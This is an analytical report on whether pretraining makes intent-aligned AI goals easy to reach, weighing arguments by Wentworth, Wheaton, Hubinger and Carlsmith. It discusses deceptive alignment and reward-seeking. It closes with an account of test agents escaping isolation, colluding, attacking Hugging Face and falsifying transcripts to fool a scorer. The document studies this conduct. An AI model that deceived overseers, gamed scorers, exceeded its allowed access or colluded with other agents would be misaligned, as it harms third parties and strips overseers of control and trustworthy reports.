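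Another intervention could show whether $C$ affects behavior through expected reward. If researchers can find a separate state that predicts the score, they could change $C$ while holding the predicted score fixed. This should have little effect on the behavior of Network A, which uses its concept of intent to predict reward, but should still have its full effect on the behavior of Network B.

None of this would show *why* $C$ gained control. To find out, researchers would have to repeat post-training twice from the same starting weights, with $C$ altered to track only approval in one run and only intent in the other, and compare how much $C$'s influence grew. This is the most relevant test for Dretske's theory, but it would matter much less for deployment functions, which depend on how people use the finished system.

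Developers can also train the network on cases that separate intent from its rivals. Rewarding the intended response in these cases makes the network more likely to behave as they want. On theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, it also adds to the history that determines content, so the cases help determine what a state is about as well as reveal it. But separating intent from one rival at a time isn't enough. If the written specification conflicts with intent while raters, reward and the helpful character all agree with intent, a network could get the right answer by following the majority. Some cases should therefore set the specification, the usual tastes of raters and the habits of a helpful character against intent all at once. The network would then need other evidence of what the designers want, such as an account of what the summaries are for.

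Computed reward is a special case. Whatever the developers reinforce gets the reward by definition, so no training example can reinforce the intended response while giving it a low reward. Developers can only separate intent from the reward that the network has reason to *expect*. For example, the prompt could describe a scoring program that gives points for invented side effects, while the real program rewards a truthful summary. After enough of these examples, though, a network that wanted reward might learn not to trust descriptions of scoring programs.

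This test would be more informative if researchers ran it after training, with the weights frozen, and also looked inside the network. If the network's reward-predicting state forecasts more points for inventing side effects, and the network still writes a truthful summary, then something other than expected reward has determined its choice. To connect that choice with intent, researchers would also have to change what the designers want and see whether the summary changes to match.

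## Does pretraining make an intent-aligned goal easy to reach?

Developers can choose training cases that separate intent from its rivals. Some researchers have suggested that they may not need to do much of this, because pretraining already gives a network the concept it needs. Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining gives the network a good concept of what people intend before the network has goals of its own.
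2. Training can connect this concept to the network's choices more easily than it can build a new goal.
3. Training favours the concept of intent over concepts of rival conditions, such as approval or reward.
4. The connection survives later training.

If all four are true, ordinary training will probably produce a network that wants what its designers intend. This version of the argument is a reconstruction. John Wentworth and David Wheaton have each defended parts of it, but Wentworth was writing about human values in general, and Wheaton about whether networks would deceive the people training them. Neither relies on Dretske's theory.

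### Wentworth's estimate of 10%

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagines a simulation of some people that is accurate down to the molecule. It would contain all the information about their values, since it could predict everything they did. But someone who wanted to give those values to an AI as a goal wouldn't know where in the simulation to find them. Wentworth concludes that pointing to human values within a model is harder than getting the model to contain them.

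Real networks may make the pointing easier. They can't keep track of every molecule, so they have to summarise. Networks trained only to predict often represent something as complicated as a tree with a single neuron or a single direction in activation space. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that they summarise human values in a similar way, since people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. His main reason was the idea of natural abstractions, but he has since said that he is agnostic about whether human values are one, so he might give a different figure today.

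Wentworth then considers training such a network on data about what people want. Every way of collecting this data has faults, and a learner that fits the data perfectly will learn the faults too. He hopes the data will be too noisy for the learner to detect them. The learner already has a simple representation of human values that predicts the data fairly well, so it might rely on that and never find a better predictor.

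For this to work, the data must be good enough to show that human values are relevant, but bad enough to hide the faults in how people collected them. Wentworth warns that no data may meet both conditions. We can get a rough idea of the difficulty with a calculation of our own. Suppose raters label responses as good or bad, and their taste differs from what the designers intend in 5% of cases. Random slips also reverse a fraction $q$ of the labels. Only the cases where taste and intent differ can tell a learner which of the two the labels follow. If the learner judges each hypothesis by how probable it makes the labels, each of these cases shifts the natural logarithm of the odds towards taste by an average of

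$$(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Suppose pretraining leaves the learner favouring intent by a million to one. If slips affect 5% of labels, about 100 labels are enough, on average, to cancel this head start. If slips affect 40%, it takes about 3,400. Noise does protect the concept of intent, as Wentworth hopes, but even the experiment on insecure code used more examples than that (6,000). These figures assume an ideal reasoner, which gradient descent isn't, and a network that couldn't represent the raters' taste might rely on intent for much longer. But a network trained on a large part of the internet can probably represent what people like fairly well.

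Wentworth expects most training objectives to fail because even a little data would distinguish them from human values. Developers might still succeed by trial and error if they kept the AIs that seemed to do what people wanted. But this would select for AIs that *seem* to do what people want, which brings back the original problem. He therefore gives training a 10–20% chance of working even if the network does represent human values simply. Multiplying by 70% gives

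$$0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14,$$

or about 10% overall. In the long term, he thinks the chance may be half that.

Evidence since 2020 bears mainly on the 70%. For example, Kwon's probes suggest that pretraining gives networks some of the concepts they would need. There is much less new evidence for raising the 10–20%, which depends on what training does with those concepts.

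### Understanding before wanting

Wheaton puts the chance that deceptive alignment will arise by default in AI powerful enough to transform the world at less than 1%. A deceptively aligned network behaves well in training so that it can later pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. To do this, it must have goals that extend beyond the current training task, know what its developers want and know that it is in training. Wheaton thinks the order in which a network acquires these properties makes deception very unlikely.

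Wheaton argues that pretraining doesn't reward a network for predicting one word badly to predict a later one well, so it gives the network no reason to develop long-term goals. But pretraining does teach it what following directions and behaving ethically involve. When post-training starts to give the network goals, it therefore already has a concept of what its developers want. If it pursues something else, it will do worse on some training cases, and the updates will push it towards the concept it already has. He expects this to happen well before the network cares about anything in the distant future.

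Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, agrees that if a network understood the training goal before it had goals of its own, training would probably point it at that goal rather than at a substitute. But he asks how much understanding would be enough, since an early concept of what the developers want might be so rough that it was only another substitute. He can imagine a mind that pursues a rough goal, "whatever that turns out to mean", and keeps refining it as it learns. He finds Wheaton's account plausible if that is a simple way for a mind to work, but if it is complicated, the network may settle permanently on the rough version.

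Wheaton replies that the network only has to pursue its best current concept of what the developers want, not such an open-ended goal. If the concept is wrong, the network can't be deceiving anyone, because it has no better concept to compare with its own goal. Its mistakes will lower its score, and training will correct them. Wheaton thinks correcting a concept already in use is a much smaller change than creating a second concept and making that the goal.

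This is a good reply to the worry about deception, but it doesn't get us to an intent-aligned goal. Suppose a network pursues a slightly wrong idea of what its designers want, and each round of training makes the idea more accurate. The network itself may have no interest in finding out where it is wrong. Once the designers freeze its weights, it will go on pursuing the last version, even if they tell it they have changed their minds. A network with a de dicto goal would look for its own mistakes, and Kokotajlo's open-ended mind comes closer to that than Wheaton's does.

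Another participant in the discussion objected that a network could represent a goal perfectly in the part that predicts the world without using it in the part that approves plans. o3's ten correct answers about its own cheating illustrate this well. But Wheaton assumes that training will connect the two parts, not that they are already connected.

A pretrained network probably also starts with some inclinations. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, a model with only ordinary pretraining chose misaligned actions fairly often. It may only have been predicting what an AI in a story would do, and nothing suggests that it had long-term goals. Even so, post-training would have had to change this tendency as well as connect the model's concept of intent to its behavior.

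### Having the goal, pointing to it or pretending

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He describes three ways a network could match a training goal, using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do what it requires, and studies it closely to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal follows it because he fears hell, though he would rather do something else.

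A network like Jesus would have the designers' goal built into its own values. A network like Luther would have a goal that points to its understanding of what the designers want, which is close to what this report calls an intent-aligned goal. A network like Pascal would pretend to share the designers' goal. All three would do equally well in training, so the designers couldn't tell from the training scores which one they had.

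Which goal researchers get depends on which one gradient descent reaches most easily. Hubinger compares this to training a network to distinguish blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. If researchers then swap the colours, the network sorts the objects by colour, although sorting by shape would have fitted the training data just as well.

Hubinger thinks training is very unlikely to give a network a complicated goal. His example is an AI that learns to collect a coin in a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. Going right works as well as looking for the coin, so a more accurate goal doesn't improve performance until the coin moves. Even in more varied games, refining a goal that is already nearly right improves performance less and less, and learning more about the world usually helps more. So the network will probably come to understand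 what its designers want while its own goals are still crude.

Training can then improve the network by replacing its crude goals with a pointer to this understanding. Hubinger finds this more plausible than building the goal in, but still thinks it would be difficult. The network might instead point to whatever a particular person says, or to whatever is stored on a particular computer. He compares the network to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother, even if that is a human. Each such mistake lowers the score in some cases, and training may need many steps to correct them all.

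Hubinger and Wheaton agree that understanding will probably come before accurate goals, but draw opposite conclusions. Wheaton thinks early understanding gives training something to point the network's goal at. Hubinger thinks it also makes pretending possible, because a network that knows what its designers want can use this knowledge to score well, whatever its own goal is. He believes deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning.

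The disagreement depends largely on when networks acquire long-term goals. Pretending is useful only to a network that has goals that extend beyond training. Wheaton expects developers to train networks on short tasks first, which would give the right goal time to take hold. That may have been reasonable, but developers now want agents that can work for days, and they may not wait until a model's goals are right before training it on long tasks.

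Carlsmith examined these arguments in a report and reached a conclusion between the two. He considered an AI that was somewhat more capable than humans, pursued goals, understood its situation and had been trained by standard methods. He estimated a chance of about 25% that such an AI would be performing well in training largely to gain power later. He worries most that a great many long-term goals would give an AI a reason to pretend, while only a few specific goals would lead it to behave well without pretending. But he doesn't think we can simply count the possible goals, because training might strongly favour some over others.

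He also gives reasons to expect less pretending. An AI that pretends has to work out that good behaviour serves its real goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal. This takes effort that an honest AI could spend on the task. Pretending might have one advantage, which is that the AI's real goal could be very simple, but Carlsmith doubts that this is worth much. Suppose a network has a trillion weights and uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up

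$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^4} = 10^6$$

weights, or a millionth of the network. Even this overstates the saving, because a capable network needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand people. The only extra cost of an honest goal is the cost of pointing to a concept that is already there, and Carlsmith thinks this may be extremely small.

This is probably the best argument that connecting an existing concept is easy. But it applies to every concept the network has, including those designers wouldn't want it to use.

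### Approval and reward are easy to connect too

Pretraining teaches a network about much more than intentions. Human writing is full of employees who flatter their managers and students who care only about their marks. It also includes technical papers on reinforcement learning, and Hubinger points out that a language model needs a lot of information about machine learning to predict them. A pretrained network therefore has concepts of approval, reward and deception, and later training could connect any of them to its choices.

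Kokotajlo uses this against the claim that training favours intent. Human raters have biases, so they will sometimes reward a model for saying something false and penalise it for telling the truth. Some of these errors are random, but a network could learn to predict others. The ratings also pass through a reward model before they affect the network, and the reward itself is a number stored on a chip. Kokotajlo thinks that if a network understood all this before it acquired goals, it would probably end up trying to get high ratings from those particular people or to make the number as high as possible.

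He grants that this doesn't refute Wheaton, who had set aside networks that pursue reward directly. But it shows that we can learn little about intent from Wheaton's 1%. Even if Wheaton is right, the other 99% includes networks that want approval, want reward or follow instructions too literally, as well as networks that want what their designers intend.

Hubinger gives one reason to worry less about reward. "The reward signal" could mean the result of a calculation or the state of some transistors, among other things, and both are complicated for the network to specify. He expects a network to point to something more familiar, perhaps something about humans. This is a fair point about computed reward, but it doesn't reduce the worry about approval, since a network trained on human writing will be very familiar with people liking things.

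Kokotajlo himself raises a more encouraging comparison. The brain presumably learns by something like reward, but we wouldn't expect children who were taught about their brains' reward circuits to spend their lives trying to stimulate them. He suggests two possible explanations, that some people do live mainly for their own happiness and that children start to pursue goals before they know anything about reward, but he doesn't find either very convincing. Wheaton rejects the comparison, although it could have supported his view, because he doesn't think people acquire their values by anything like gradient descent.

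Wheaton replies that if the training goal is to follow directions within ethical limits, it is hard to imagine a substitute that would match it in a wide variety of cases. But if raters supply the scores, their approval matches those scores better than the designers' intentions do. Training on cases where approval and intent differ favors intent only if the scores in those cases match intent. This is why intent eventually lost control to approval in the toy calculation, despite its head start.

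The claim that training favours intent is therefore the weakest premise in the argument. Its truth depends on what developers reward when intent and its alternatives conflict, so no amount of pretraining can make it true. Pretraining can make the concept of intent easier to use, which might matter a lot if rewards rarely depart from intent or developers stop training early.

### Alien drives

In Carlsmith's summary of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead predict that AIs built by current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. They think the world such an AI most wanted would contain almost nothing that humans value. An important comparison for them is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them other desires.

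Carlsmith replies that early humans and their ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have turned it into a motive. Language models learn human concepts during pretraining, so those concepts are at least available to shape the models' goals. He also notes that researchers have found features inside models that people can recognise, and that developers haven't found it very hard to train models to be reasonable assistants.

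People do have the concept of genetic fitness now, but very few have made it their goal. So a mind probably has to have the right concept while its goals are still forming, not just eventually. This makes Wheaton's point about order important even for someone who rejects the rest of his argument.

Carlsmith thinks the prediction of alien drives is plausible, and he doesn't claim to have shown that AI motives will be human-like. In a talk in December 2025, he showed some of the reasoning that an OpenAI model wrote while deciding whether to cheat. The reasoning repeated the same meaningless phrases about illusions and marinade, which is hard to explain by any familiar human motive.

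He also disputes that strange motives must lead to disaster. An image classifier can mistake a gorilla for a school bus if someone alters the picture in just the right way, but it still classifies most new pictures correctly. Similarly, an AI with slightly wrong motives might behave well in all the situations that mattered, especially if its job was to follow instructions safely rather than run the world. If so, an imperfect concept of intent might still be a useful goal. Carlsmith agrees, though, that searching hard through many options could make small errors much more serious, as in the earlier example of a network that chooses among 1,000 plans.

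### Would the connection last?

Suppose that post-training did connect a network's concept of intent to its choices. Someone defending Wheaton's side of the discussion argued that goals tend to sustain themselves. A person who has often enjoyed eating apples will keep looking for them, and so will enjoy more of them. Similarly, a network that tries to do what its designers intend will get most of its rewards by doing so, and those rewards will strengthen the goal.

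This works only as long as pursuing the goal keeps earning the reward. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, a small share of examples that favoured profit led a model to mostly abandon its Charter. The model never had a firm intent-aligned goal, but the result suggests that a connection made in one part of training may not withstand a few systematic exceptions in another.

Carlsmith gives an example that suggests a slower kind of change. Suppose you could earn a huge sum for charity by stacking bricks in a desert for a million years, while a machine continually adjusted your brain to make you better at stacking them. You might end up obsessed with bricks, or preferring different charities. Carlsmith uses this to question whether an AI that pretended to be aligned could protect its goals during training. The same worry applies to an AI with good goals. If developers trained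 it long enough on automatically scored coding problems, it might come to care about passing tests, even if it had at first cared about what the developers wanted.

An intent-aligned network would also have less reason than a pretender to protect its goal, because it would want its designers' intentions fulfilled, and they would normally intend to be able to retrain it. If a scoring program rewarded cheating, the network might warn them, but it shouldn't secretly resist the training. The goal's survival would therefore depend on the designers noticing the problem or listening to the warning.

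*Alignment By Default* avoids some of this difficulty because Wentworth doesn't expect this route to alignment to be reliable as AI advances. He hopes that one aligned AI could help people find better methods for its successors. He considers this a best case, because an AI with a basically correct model of human values would be less likely to pass on errors that grew with each generation. But people would have to trust the AI's help with no sure way of telling whether it was aligned.

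### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to want

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and what seemed to motivate them. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

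OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. But an estimated 30–40% of the programs couldn't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

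The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. The agents were wrong about the scorer, which didn't check transcripts. They could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

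The agents spent days preparing to deceive a check that didn't exist, which a simple habit of exploiting whatever the scorer rewarded wouldn't explain. Their actions depended on what they believed about the scorer, and they tried many means to the same end, as we would expect of something with a goal. Their belief that nobody had authorised the attack evidently influenced them much less. In this respect they behaved more like Network A, which acts on beliefs about what earns points, than like Network B, which acts on beliefs about what its designers want.

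But a desire for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that risked making them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. Some of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances of success by looking at a flag, and other agents pressured them to take part. But Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help other agents. One researcher told them that earlier training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases, which might explain the inclination, but they didn't investigate this.

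There is little sign that the agents were behaving well for the moment to pursue some distant goal, as Hubinger's Pascal does. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did develop ways of falsifying their transcripts, but they did so to fool the automatic scorer.

So several descriptions of what the agents wanted fit their behavior. They might have wanted high scores for themselves, success for the whole group, or to complete their tasks by any means, with the scorer as the last obstacle. They might also have been playing a determined hacker, in which case "wanted" may be too strong. An experimenter could separate some of these by convincing an agent that the scorer checked only the flag. An agent that wanted a high score should then submit the flag and stop, while one playing a hacker might carry on. To test for an intent-aligned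 goal, the experimenter could tell the agent that its designers would rather it report that a task was impossible, but that the scorer would give this report no points. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run tests like these on the main model because they had no access to it.

Their evidence has other limits. They studied agents that had found the message board, so the evidence doesn't show how a typical agent would behave. The main model was unusually persistent, and OpenAI never meant to release it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although some of the attackers were copies of that model. They warn that it may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably.

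The investigation did not examine how the agents' behaviour arose during training, so we can't tell from the incident which premise of the argument failed. The agents knew that the attack was out of scope, so they had at least some of the understanding that pretraining is supposed to provide. Training may never have connected this understanding firmly to their choices, or it may have favoured scores over it whenever the two conflicted. Either would be a problem for the idea that intent-aligned goals are easy to reach.

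Without transcripts like these, misbehaviour tells us even less about what a model wants. Suppose we knew only that a model had sometimes exceeded its authorised scope in testing. That wouldn't show that it had no desire to do what its designers intended. It might have misunderstood the limits, ignored them out of habit, or wanted to respect them but wanted to finish the task more, just as someone who wants to keep a promise may break it under pressure.
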